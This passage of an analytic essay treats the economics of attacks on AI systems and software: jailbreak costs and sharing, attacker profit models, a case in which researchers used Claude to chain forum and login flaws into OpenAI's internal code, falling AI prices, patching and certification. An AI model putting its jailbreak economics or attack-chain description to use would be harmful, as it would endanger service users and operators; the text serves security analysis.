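In this formula, s is the chance that a theft succeeds, L is the loot, k is the chance of conviction, F is the fine or its equivalent in money, and e is the chance that a theft exposes the flaw. Suppose thefts succeed 80% of the time and yield $1,000, and the thief has a 1% chance of a $20,000 fine. Each theft is then worth $600 on average. If one theft in 20 exposes the flaw, the flaw is worth $12,000. If better monitoring raises that to one in ten, the flaw's value falls to $6,000, even though no individual theft has become harder.

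The calculation is different for a thief who automates the attack and robs all his victims before a patch is ready. Schechter and Smith assume that he loses all the loot if any one theft gives him away. If each extra victim adds 1 percentage point to his risk of being caught, he does best to rob 50 victims, and on average he keeps 25 victims' loot. If each adds 2 points, he does best to rob 25 and keeps half as much. But the added risk is tiny when every victim uses the same defence, because an attack that gets past it once without raising an alarm will probably do so again. Schechter and Smith therefore recommend varied, customised defences. They also warn that a thief can get a standard security product and practise against it. Someone planning to attack the bank's assistant could likewise practise on the developer's public model.

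A patch the next morning won't deter a thief who can copy all of a bank's customer records in an hour. To guard against this, the bank needs limits that apply from the first request, such as a cap on how many accounts one session can look up.

### Why many possible attacks never happen

Conventional crime provides some evidence that attackers respond to cost. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) points out that most of the roughly two billion people using the internet were careless, but few had their accounts hijacked. In one survey the paper cites, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked each year below 5%. If criminals exploited every weakness they could, far more people would have been victims.

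Florêncio and Herley explain this by treating an attack as a business that must make money across everyone it targets:

profit = (1 − f) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + …) − C

For each person, p is the chance that the attack works and G is what the attacker would gain. The bank or another service stops the fraud with probability f, and C is the cost of attacking the whole group. A few easy victims don't make the attack profitable unless the attacker can tell who they are.

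Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password. A program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people, and the bank username for 1%. If these facts are unrelated, the attack opens one account for every million people targeted. If each account holds $100 and 100 criminals are trying the same attack, each can expect to make $1 per million people. Searching for a million dogs' names costs much more than that, so nobody bothers, and even the people who use their dog's name as a password are left alone. Florêncio and Herley conclude that people can get away with being careless as long as they are careless in different ways.

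The factor f is especially useful to defenders because it reduces income from every kind of attack, including kinds nobody has thought of. Florêncio and Herley suggest that a bank may gain more from improving fraud detection than from helping customers avoid being hacked.

Their reasoning is less reassuring when millions of people use the same AI system. If all the bank's customers depend on one lookup tool, a single prompt may expose every account, so differences between the customers' own weaknesses no longer protect them. The attacker can also check whether the prompt works by trying it once. Someone using a jailbreak may not need to find victims, because they want the model's answer. Evidence from ordinary internet crime shows that many weaknesses go unexploited when exploiting them isn't profitable, but it probably understates how often attacks on a shared AI system will be worth the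 effort.

### Attackers who don't need a profit

Florêncio and Herley leave out attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and those who want one particular victim. Schechter and Smith make a similar exception for terrorists, who benefit from damage whether or not they steal anything and may think they have little to lose if caught. Cost stops someone who wants to make a chemical weapon only if it exceeds his budget, which is Vassilev's test. Fast patching is also less useful against him, because he may need only one good answer and could get it before a patch on the second day.

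Cost still restricts this kind of attacker. Few people who want to cause mass harm have both a large budget and experience in breaking models, and hiring an expert means telling someone else about the plan. A long search for a working attack also gives the developer many chances to notice. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of leading to an investigation. An attacker who needs 500 attempts has a 92% chance of triggering at least one investigation before finishing, compared with about 5% for an attacker who needs ten. Making the search longer therefore helps even against someone with unlimited money, if investigators can connect attempts from different accounts.

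This reply is much weaker for intelligence services, which have money, experts and practice at staying hidden. It also fails if attackers can search for a prompt on their own computers and send the target only the finished one.

### Moving to an easier target

An attacker who finds one model too hard to break may use another. Florêncio and Herley give an example from payment cards. Researchers had found a way to make a European card terminal accept a stolen card without the right PIN. Criminals had little reason to use it, because European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked PIN protection. The PIN protected European cardholders but may not have reduced card theft.

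How much attackers' ability to switch targets weakens the case for hardening a system depends on what they want. A thief who wants money from a particular bank's customers can't get it by jailbreaking a different model, although he can target another bank. Someone who wants instructions or code can use any model that is good enough, including one he can download and run himself.

Making the best model more expensive to jailbreak may reduce what an attacker earns even if he switches to a weaker one. Suppose a criminal could earn $20,000 with help from the best model and $8,000 with help from a weaker one that costs almost nothing to jailbreak. Once a jailbreak of the best model costs more than $12,000, he is better off with the weaker model. Hardening the best model has then cut his earnings by more than half without stopping him. If the weaker model improves until he could earn $19,000 with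 it, most of that reduction disappears. The developer of the best model may see fewer attacks on its own service and overestimate how much harm it has prevented.

FAR.AI's estimated prices for a chemical-weapons jailbreak ranged from $102 on one model to more than $14,200 on others. Raising the price on the models that already cost the most to jailbreak will do little to stop attackers who could get what they need from the $102 model, until that model is harder to jailbreak too. This strengthens the case for a minimum standard that every developer has to meet.

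### Sharing one discovery

Attackers can share a jailbreak once someone finds it, which lowers the cost for each of them. If 1,000 people split the cost of a $5,000 search, each pays $5, and anyone who copies the result from a public forum pays nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that handmade jailbreaks spread much more widely on online forums than the strings of odd characters that researchers find through heavy computation.

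Attackers lose more by sharing some methods than others. Thieves who break into the same bank account have to divide the money, but everyone who asks a jailbroken model for the same instructions gets a full answer, so the person who found the jailbreak loses nothing by sharing it.

On the other hand, sharing a jailbreak makes its discovery much more likely. If each use has a 1% chance of exposing it, someone who uses it 20 times has an 82% chance of keeping it secret. After 1,000 uses by a crowd, that chance is about one in 23,000. A developer that monitors its service and reads the forums should usually learn of a popular jailbreak quickly, though many people may use it first. A small group that shares a jailbreak privately and uses it sparingly is harder to catch.

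In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, Ransbotham and Mitra measured a similar race in ordinary software by studying attempts to exploit 333 vulnerabilities at firms that used a security service in 2006 and 2007. When someone made a flaw public immediately, attacks spread about 12 days sooner and reached slightly more firms, but the number of attempts fell by about 3.6%. Ransbotham and Mitra think attackers rushed to try many firms and gave up on those that had already protected themselves. They warn that firms without such a service may have fared worse, because attackers could turn to them instead.

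### Rare disasters and the defender's budget

The inequality compares the attacker's gain with the attacker's cost and leaves out the victims' losses. A vandal might gain nothing from an attack that costs other people a billion dollars. If a single successful attack could do that much harm, knowing that most attackers would lose money is not very reassuring.

Raising attackers' costs can still be very valuable in such cases. If hardening cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 10% to 1%, it prevents an average of $900 million of harm a year. But a 1% chance each year is still about a 10% chance over ten years, which few people would accept if they could avoid it. For such dangers, a developer has to limit what a successful attacker could do, or an examiner has to consider refusing approval.

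Defenders also have budgets. Florêncio and Herley point out that it is irrational for a user to spend more on preventing an attack than he would lose to it on average, and the same is true of a company. Suppose a full-time team for testing and patching costs $2 million a year. That is 20 cents per customer for a developer with ten million customers, but $100 per customer for a bank with 20,000, which may be more than the bank could lose to attacks. Attacks may therefore continue for longer than the bank can afford to defend itself, even if each one costs more than it earns, because new attackers with new ideas keep arriving.

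The defender's main advantage is that one patch can protect every customer, while each attacker who can't obtain someone else's discovery has to pay for a search. A small bank can benefit from this by using a shared service or by turning off features it can't afford to defend. It can also wait to see which attacks occur before spending heavily. Florêncio and Herley cite a model by Boehme and Moore in which it can be rational to spend too little on security until attackers show which threats are real. Waiting is sensible for a flaw that exposes a few account balances, but it would be reckless for one that could kill people.

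### What AI changes for attackers

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar calculation, multiplying the profit from each victim by the number of victims and subtracting the cost of finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack. Attackers have concentrated on popular software because a program with ten million users has 1,000 times as many potential victims as one with 10,000, but is less than 1,000 times harder to break.

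Suppose a flaw in the less popular program costs $50,000 to find and earns $1 from each of its 10,000 users. An attacker would lose $40,000. If a language model cut the cost to $5,000, the attacker would make $5,000, and thousands of small programs that nobody had bothered to attack could become profitable targets. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the flaws the model reports are not real, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

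AI also reduces the effort needed to learn which victims are worth attacking. Herley argued in an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, that attacks requiring effort for each victim reach far fewer people than automated ones, so the attacker needs victims whose wealth is easy to see. Carlini and colleagues tested how well language models could replace that effort, using half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company. A standard tool for finding sensitive data found just over 300 passwords, and almost a third of the items it flagged were wrong. A language model found more than 600, with under 5% wrong.

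The language model cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the standard tool. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents. Without human help, a model also found blackmail material, including an executive's affair with a colleague. An attacker with such a tool can choose a different threat for each victim, which previously took too much human work. Careless people are therefore losing the protection of being hard to single out.

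### How researchers reached OpenAI's code

In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues considered language models worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. By September 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron had described using Claude to get into an internal OpenAI software repository. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, reports that they went from investigating an image-processing flaw to reaching the repository in less than 72 hours.

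The researchers began with OpenAI's community forum, which runs on a program called Discourse. They uploaded an image made to exploit a flaw in the image-processing software and took control of the forum's server. A second flaw, in the login shared by several OpenAI services, gave them access to the accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, both on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. One of these people was an OpenAI employee whose Codex account was connected to the company's internal code. The researchers used that account to propose a harmless change as proof of access, and avoided looking at sensitive information.

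Claude Opus 4.8 had helped them discover the image flaw but could not produce a reliable attack on the standard version of Discourse. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, and with that model they had a working attack overnight. Like the robot lawnmower in Mayoral-Vilches's example, the forum had become much easier to attack even though it had not changed.

The flaw in the image software also affected dozens of other major online services, so a criminal could have spread the cost of the search over many targets. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report and paid a $6,500 reward. The repair was fast, but a criminal would not have reported the flaw, so OpenAI would have had to notice the intrusion itself.

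The 72 hours understate the effort somewhat, because Hacktron had begun looking for weaknesses at AI companies a few months earlier. Its researchers were also experienced, so the case doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same. They used ordinary flaws in the software around the model and did not break a model's safeguards, so a better jailbreak filter at OpenAI would not have fixed those flaws.

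### How fast a cost barrier could erode

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, bases this on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a difficult science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

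If the entire cost of an attack fell at that rate, a barrier of c₀ dollars would fall to c₀ / 13ᵗ dollars after t years, halving about every 14 weeks. Estimates vary by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics benchmark and a 3.23-fold fall on another. The table applies the 13-fold and 3.23-fold rates to the jailbreak that costs $5,000 and earns $500 a day on one system.

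| Time since the first measurement | Cost at 13-fold a year | Patch needed within | Cost at 3.23-fold a year | Patch needed within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $5,000 | 10 days | $5,000 | 10 days |
| 6 months | $1,387 | 2.8 days | $2,782 | 5.6 days |
| 1 year | $385 | 18 hours | $1,548 | 3.1 days |
| 2 years | $30 | 85 minutes | $479 | 23 hours |

If the company repaired the flaw in 14 hours, as OpenAI did, the attack would still lose money after one year at the faster rate, but not after two. To keep the cost at $5,000, the company would have to make the search take 13 times as much AI work each year as the year before. A certificate that recorded only the original $5,000 would be badly out of date within months.

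The price of AI performance is only a proxy for the cost of an attack, which may fall more slowly. Part of that cost is usually human work. If $4,000 of the $5,000 pays an expert and $1,000 pays for AI, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI lowers the total only to about $4,077. Attackers also have to pay for accounts, avoid bans and turn their access into money. A cheap model may refuse to help with an attack, so the attacker may first have to jailbreak that model too. A science test also doesn't measure how well a model can search for weaknesses in a live system that its operator is monitoring.

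The cost of an attack can also fall much faster than the table suggests. If a new model can do the expert's work, the $4,000 may disappear in a day. Epoch AI can track the price of a test score only after some model has achieved it, so its estimate doesn't capture the moment when a task first becomes possible. For Hacktron, reliably exploiting the forum became possible when Opus 5 came out. Roodman and Bye also find that prices fall fastest at first, 75-fold a year, and that after two years the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year. An attack that only the newest models can carry out may therefore become cheap especially quickly.

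Evidence on whether cheaper attacks have led to more victims is mixed. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 reported attacks in 2025 in which attackers used or probably used AI, and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI reportedly did some of the attack work in 79 of the 177, compared with 13 of the 80. But the database counts only attacks that somebody noticed and published, and people may now be looking harder. *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* (Edelman, 2026) found no detectable rise between June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But a poll of individuals can miss attacks on companies, and three months is a short time. Florêncio and Herley's work also gives a reason to expect a delay before any rise in victims, since criminals still need a way to make money from attacks that AI has made possible.

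Defenders can buy the same cheap AI as attackers. OpenAI admits that it underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities, and Greg Brockman describes using those models to help secure the company's own code (*The Defender's Window*). If both sides can search 13 times as much for the same money, the defender may find the easy weaknesses first and keep c from falling. But defenders still have to repair the weaknesses they find. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious software flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos. Each disclosure helps defenders only after someone writes a patch and the people who run the software install it. Until then, it can also tell attackers where to look.

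## What software security shows about patching and certification

Supporters of continuous monitoring and patching base much of their confidence on ordinary software, whose makers have been finding and patching flaws for decades. The benefits of that work have been surprisingly hard to measure. Software also has a long history of certification, which shows that a certificate can conflict with a patch.

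### Whether fixing flaws makes a program safer

Publishing a patch helps attackers as well as users, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla asked whether the benefit outweighs this harm. He imagines a researcher who is the first to find a flaw in a popular program. If she tells the maker, it publishes a fix, and attackers break into the machines of people who haven't installed it. If she keeps quiet, nothing happens unless a criminal finds the same flaw. The criminal can then use it secretly until someone notices and the flaw becomes public, after which the wider attacks happen anyway.

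Let r be the chance that a criminal finds the flaw, S the cost of the secret attacks and U the cost of the public ones. Telling the maker reduces the expected damage only if:

r × (S + U) > U

The chance r depends on how many flaws the program has. The researcher and the criminal may well find the same flaw if there are 50, but they probably won't if there are 50,000, and then fixing one makes hardly any difference. Rescorla therefore looked for signs that programs run out of flaws. If they do, people should report fewer flaws in a given version as it gets older.

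He used ICAT, a public index of flaws run by NIST, as it stood in May 2003. He examined four products: Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). None showed a statistically significant downward trend. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only 1999 showed a clear decline. Looking only at severe flaws made little difference. When he pooled all the data, which exaggerates any decline, he estimated that finding half of the flaws would take about 2.5 years.

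Rescorla argued that even if someone eventually finds every flaw, people would rather suffer the public attacks later than now. If they discount future losses by 3% a year, telling the maker is worthwhile only when secret discovery would make the total damage about 12% worse. He concluded that the evidence could not justify the effort going into finding flaws, and suggested moving some of that effort into faster patching and recovery. But he said his data were in bad shape, and 39 flaws are too few to rule out a modest decline.

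Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), blamed the data. ICAT did not reliably record when a flaw had entered a program, so they traced each flaw by hand through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security high priority and publish every change. People reported 140 flaws in OpenBSD between May 1998 and November 2005, and 87 of these were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that the expected gap between reports grew from about 20 days to 42 over the period, and that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws.

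This study is good evidence that patching can gradually make a program safer, but the process was slow even for a team that cared about security. Finding half of the known old flaws took more than two and a half years. The code was also unusually stable, with 61% of the final version unchanged since the first. Nobody recorded how many people were looking for flaws, so reports may have fallen partly because researchers lost interest.

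Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs had fewer flaws per line of code as they aged, but newly written code did not reliably improve. Patching therefore made the programs safer but did not stop developers from making new mistakes.

Firefox has since shown that a decline can be misleading. Shi and colleagues counted 1,630 flaws in it between 2011 and 2020, or about 15 a month. In one month of 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 with AI's help, about 28 times that rate. The two counts may use different definitions, but a difference this large suggests that Firefox still had many flaws that people had not known how to find.

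A rise in reported flaws can also be a good sign. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, let attackers read the memory of web servers. After it became public in 2014, OpenSSL's developers tripled their monthly code changes, and by the end of 2016 they had found and fixed 91 flaws. Hardly anyone had been checking the software before Heartbleed, so a buyer who compared only the number of known flaws would have preferred the earlier version.

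### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers have also tried to measure r more directly. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon presented a 2017 RAND study of 207 exploits (working methods of using a flaw) dating from 2002 to 2016. They came from a private group that she treats as a stand-in for a nation state. The underlying flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. About a quarter became public within 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and published 5.7% of the group's secret flaws in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

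Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more overlap in *Taking Stock*. They examined over 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and counted how many had been reported by two separate parties. The overall rate was 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the second reports came within a month of the first. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for about three years. Herr and colleagues also cite Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, which found a rate of just under 8% in Microsoft's security bulletins.

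Rescorla's inequality shows what these rates would mean if they applied to criminals.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of rediscovery | Secret attacks must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon, one year | 5.7% | 16.5 times the public attacks |
| Ozment | 8% | 11.5 times |
| Herr and colleagues | 12.7% | 6.9 times |
| Ablon, 14 years | 40% | 1.5 times |

The low rediscovery rates suggest that publishing a flaw may do more harm than good, but none of these studies could observe which flaws criminals had found. Ablon compared one group's secret flaws with publicly known ones, and warns that her results apply only to similar collections. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people chose to report, often for a reward, and rewards probably lead people to search in the same places. When a critic insisted that different people usually find the same bugs, Rescorla (2004) replied in a mailing-list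 discussion of his paper that the question had not been studied enough.

AI probably raises r, because defenders and criminals who run similar models on the same code are likely to find many of the same flaws. A higher r makes it more valuable to fix each flaw and more dangerous to delay.

The other way to make fixing flaws more worthwhile is to lower U. Rescorla noted that his calculation changes if a maker can fix a flaw without disclosing it. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can replace a filter for every user at once, so no unpatched customers remain to be attacked. U is then close to zero, and the fix is worthwhile even if r is small, unless the same jailbreak also works on other companies' models. Rescorla's pessimism therefore applies less to hosted AI services than to software that people install themselves.

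### How quickly people patch and attackers attack

Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, showed how much damage installing fixes slowly can do. They studied the three flaws that accounted for the most attacks reported to the CERT Coordination Center between 1996 and 1999. One flaw, in a small program called phf that was supplied with popular web servers, let an attacker run commands just by requesting a specially written web address. The person who found the flaw published the details in February 1996, and advisories over the next few weeks explained the fix. Someone released an automated attack in June. Break-ins rose sharply in August and continued until November 1998, more than two and a half years after the fix.

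The other two flaws were in programs that handle email and internet addresses. In all three cases, a patch was available at least a month before victims reported break-ins to CERT. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that prompt patching could have prevented almost all of the reported intrusions. They relied on victims who chose to come forward, and they expected sophisticated attackers to find other ways in. But they give strong evidence that ordinary attackers did most of their damage through flaws that already had patches. Their evidence also shows that automating the attacks mattered more than publishing the flaws alone, because it let people with little skill carry them out.

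Attackers now exploit flaws much sooner after a patch is released. Mandiant, Google's security-response business, estimated that they took an average of 63 days in 2018 and 2019, and only five days in 2023. Defenders are slower. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the exploited flaws in their VPNs and other internet-facing devices, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

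These figures overstate the danger of a typical flaw, because attackers never use most flaws. An organisation that knows which flaws attackers are using can fix those first. The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a list of these flaws and sets deadlines for federal agencies to patch them.

Software makers are often not the main cause of delays in patching. Shi and colleagues found that a patch was almost always ready by the time a Firefox flaw became public. In open-source projects, developers sometimes put a fix in the public code weeks or months before they announce the flaw or distribute the patch. Attackers who read the code carefully can exploit the flaw in the meantime.

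In 2026, AI greatly increased the number of patches to install. Microsoft's monthly update for October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Finding flaws used to be the slow part, but many organisations now have more fixes than they can comfortably test, while attackers can use AI to turn a published flaw into a working attack.

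### What patches break

Administrators have good reasons to be careful with patches. In open-source software, nearly 5% of security patches have harmed the program, and 7% have failed to fix the vulnerability completely.

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) works out when administrators should install a security patch. Installing it immediately risks an outage if the patch is faulty. That risk falls over time as other people discover problems and the vendor fixes them, but the risk of an attack on the unpatched system grows. An administrator should install the patch when the expected loss from a faulty patch drops below the expected loss from an attack. Using data on past patches, Beattie and colleagues found that 10 and 30 days after release were good times to install a patch.

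Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of a $100,000 outage if it installs a patch today, and a 1% chance if it waits ten days. Waiting reduces the expected loss from outages by $4,000. If a successful attack would cost $1 million, waiting makes sense only if the chance of a successful attack in those ten days is below 0.4%. Waiting was often reasonable in 2002, but it is a bad choice for a flaw that attackers start using within five days.

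The problem gets worse as the number of patches grows. If each patch had a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, independently of the others, 170 patches would cause at least one outage 16% of the time, and 1,400 patches would do so 75% of the time. No organisation runs every Microsoft product, so each would install fewer patches and face a lower risk than these figures suggest.

An update can also fail everywhere at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file of rules for detecting attacks, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The company withdrew the file in under 80 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand. If it had first sent the file to 1% of those computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. Releasing updates in stages leaves most customers exposed for a little longer, but the delay is usually worth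 it to catch a mistake like this.

In November 2026, a series of outages in the United States led officials to ask whether organisations were patching too hastily. Within a week, Microsoft's email service failed, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide, and Chase customers had trouble accessing their money. Apple's payment service also went down. On 17 November, the National Security Agency (NSA) lost a network that its employees use to share classified information.

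Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, ruled out a cyberattack. He said that institutions including the NSA were patching flaws, and that such problems happen when people take systems down and bring them back up, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* traced the outage to patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language common on websites. The NSA attributed the problem to "scheduled routine maintenance", which is compatible with Clayton's account. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026).

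The evidence about the other outages is weaker. Stanciuc cites a *Washington Sun* report, based on three unnamed people, that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws were responsible. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said each failure had a different cause. Microsoft and the FAA denied that AI was involved in theirs, according to Tangermann (2026), in *The NSA’s Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information*. Most of the organisations blamed upgrades that went wrong, but those upgrades may not have been security patches.

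The outages show that an organisation can't speed up patching just by finding more flaws. It also needs enough staff and test equipment to check the fixes, and a way to undo a bad one. The outages don't show that the NSA or the banks should have waited, because nobody knows how many attacks the same patches prevented.

### What a security certificate covers

Common Criteria, the international standard behind the EU's certification scheme, is the best-known way to certify the security of software and hardware. The maker writes a "security target", which describes what the product protects, from whom and in what environment. A licensed laboratory, usually paid by the maker, checks the product against this document, and a national body issues the certificate. The seven standard assurance levels describe how thoroughly the laboratory checks the claims. A product at level 4 has been checked more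 thoroughly than one at level 2, but it may claim weaker security.

Microsoft obtained a level 4 security certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002. The certified claims followed a US government profile meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". In July 2003, Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows, and less than four weeks later a worm called Blaster was using it to spread across the internet. The certificate was still accurate because it didn't cover determined attacks by outsiders, but a buyer who saw only "level 4" could easily have expected it to.

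The certificate covered Windows 2000 with a particular service pack and one additional fix. That version was vulnerable to Blaster, but customers who installed the July patch were no longer running exactly what had been certified. The evaluators clearly expected patches, since they had also examined how Microsoft fixed flaws, but they hadn't examined this one. Common Criteria now has a procedure for changes to certified products. The maker analyses the effect of a change, and the certifying body either extends the certificate or, if the change is major, requires another evaluation.

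FIPS 140, a standard used by the US and Canadian governments, covers cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and manage keys. US federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive information. Validation applies to a specific version, and new versions have often taken more than a year to get through the queue.

In December 2013, OpenSSL's developers announced that one of the random number generators in their validated module didn't work at all. It had passed the required tests anyway, and evidently nobody had been using it. They decided not to fix it, partly because changing a validated module took so much money and effort. Leaving it broken did little harm, since cryptographers already distrusted this generator and the developers planned to remove it. But if attackers could exploit a flaw, a developer in the same position would have to choose between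 keeping the module's validation and fixing the flaw.

### How certification has failed, and what it has achieved

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) examines security certification in banking, starting from the Ware Report, an influential 1970 study of computer security for the US Department of Defense. One example is the terminal where shoppers enter their PINs. In 2008, Cambridge researchers including Murdoch and Anderson showed that they could tap two widely used, officially approved models with simple equipment such as a paperclip. The tamper protection didn't properly cover the wire that carried card details and PINs between the terminal and the card. Most of the individual protections worked as intended, but nobody had made sure that they worked together.

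The banking industry had described the terminals as evaluated under Common Criteria, but they had no Common Criteria certificate, and the evaluation reports were secret, so outsiders could not find out what the laboratory had checked. The terminals stayed in use after the researchers published the attack.

Bond and Richard Clayton had found a similar gap in 2001. They extracted keys from an IBM security device that had the highest FIPS 140 rating, without breaking into its casing. They did this by sending the device's banking software a series of permitted commands that its designers had not expected anyone to combine. The rating covered the hardware and its basic software, but the weakness was in the banking software running on top.

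Incentives help explain these failures. The laboratory depends on the terminal's maker for its income, just as an auditor of an AI company depends on that company. Shops and cardholders rely on the result but have no say in the evaluation. A bank may benefit from the certificate even if the terminal is insecure, because in a dispute over a stolen card it can cite the certificate as evidence that the customer was careless with the PIN.

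Repeated evaluation doesn't necessarily help if every laboratory misses the same flaw. In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab described how to extract a secret key from Infineon security chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. The affected products included YubiKeys, small devices for secure login whose software owners cannot update. An attacker needs the device, expert knowledge and about €11,000 of equipment, so most owners were in little danger. Owners who were at risk could fully fix the problem only by replacing the device.

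Certification testing can catch flaws before products are sold. In an early survey of 164 modules that went through FIPS 140 testing, NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in nearly half and documentation errors in almost all. The makers had to correct these problems to get their certificates. This benefit is easy to overlook because customers never encounter the flaws, and it is hard to compare with the cost. When the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the American Common Criteria programme in 2006, it found that nobody was measuring how well the programme worked.

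Later reforms address several of these complaints. Since 2014, countries in the Common Criteria agreement have generally recognised one another's certificates only at the lower assurance levels or when the product meets a shared profile for its type. Experts from governments, laboratories and industry write these profiles together, so a maker has less freedom to choose convenient claims. Certificates also expire. The EU scheme lets a maker have its patching process evaluated along with the product, and release an urgent fix before the certifiers review it.

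FIPS 140 now has a shorter approval route for changes that fix a published flaw. In January 2025, FedRAMP went further by accepting updated versions of validated modules and prioritizing fixes for known flaws. These reforms move certification towards renewable approval. After decades of experience, the people who run these schemes have concluded that a certificate shouldn't stop anyone from installing a patch.

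### Why buffer overflows declined

Microsoft's red team expects prompt injection to follow the same course as the buffer overflow, so it matters what reduced buffer overflows. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name, and an attacker sends 100. If the program doesn't check the length, the extra 36 bytes overwrite whatever is stored next, which may include the address of the instruction the program should run after the current task. By replacing this address, the attacker can make the program run instructions of his choice. C and C++ leave the length check to programmers, and even careful ones sometimes forget it.

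One response is to fix each program when someone finds an overflow in it. Security engineers have criticised this approach as "penetrate and patch" since the 1970s, when expert teams kept breaking into military computers whose earlier flaws had been repaired. Viega and McGraw (2001) set out the main objections in *Building Secure Software*. Developers can patch only the flaws they know about. They often work in a hurry and introduce new mistakes, or fix a symptom without fixing its cause. Many users never install the patch. Experience with phf, with incomplete open-source fixes and with the flaws AI found in Firefox supports much of this criticism.

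A second response is to make overflows harder to exploit. Compilers can place a secret value next to the return address and stop the program if that value changes. Operating systems can refuse to run instructions from areas meant for data, and can move parts of a program to unpredictable places in memory. OpenBSD's developers adopted several such protections, but Ozment and Schechter could not take them into account because they counted flaws, not their severity. Ablon found that protections introduced around 2007 changed which kind of overflow the private group exploited, but did not stop the group from exploiting overflows. The most common kinds in her data were overflows on the heap, where programs keep longer-lived data, and on the stack, where they keep return addresses.

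The third response is to write programs in languages that prevent the mistake. Rust, Java and Kotlin check that an operation stays within its allotted memory, and normally stop the program if it doesn't. The best evidence of how well this works comes from Google's Android team. Memory-safety flaws, which include buffer overflows, made up 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. Their number fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022.

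Google achieved this by writing more and more of its new Android code in safer languages while leaving most of the old C and C++ code in place. This worked because new code has the most flaws. Google estimated that code five years old has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code, since people have had time to find and fix them. In November 2025, it reported roughly 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines of C and C++ code and about 0.2 per million lines of Rust.

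A rough calculation helps separate the effects of patching and redesign. Suppose developers find and fix half of a program's remaining flaws every 2.5 years, as in Rescorla's most optimistic estimate, and reports fall in proportion. If new code added no memory-safety flaws, the 223 reports in 2019 would fall to about 97 in 2022, close to the actual 85. If new code added flaws as fast as developers removed them, the number would stay at 223. Patching may therefore account for most of the old flaws that disappeared, but the total fell only because redesign reduced the number of new ones. Android still added some C and C++ code during those years, and Rescorla studied different programs, so the close match is partly luck.

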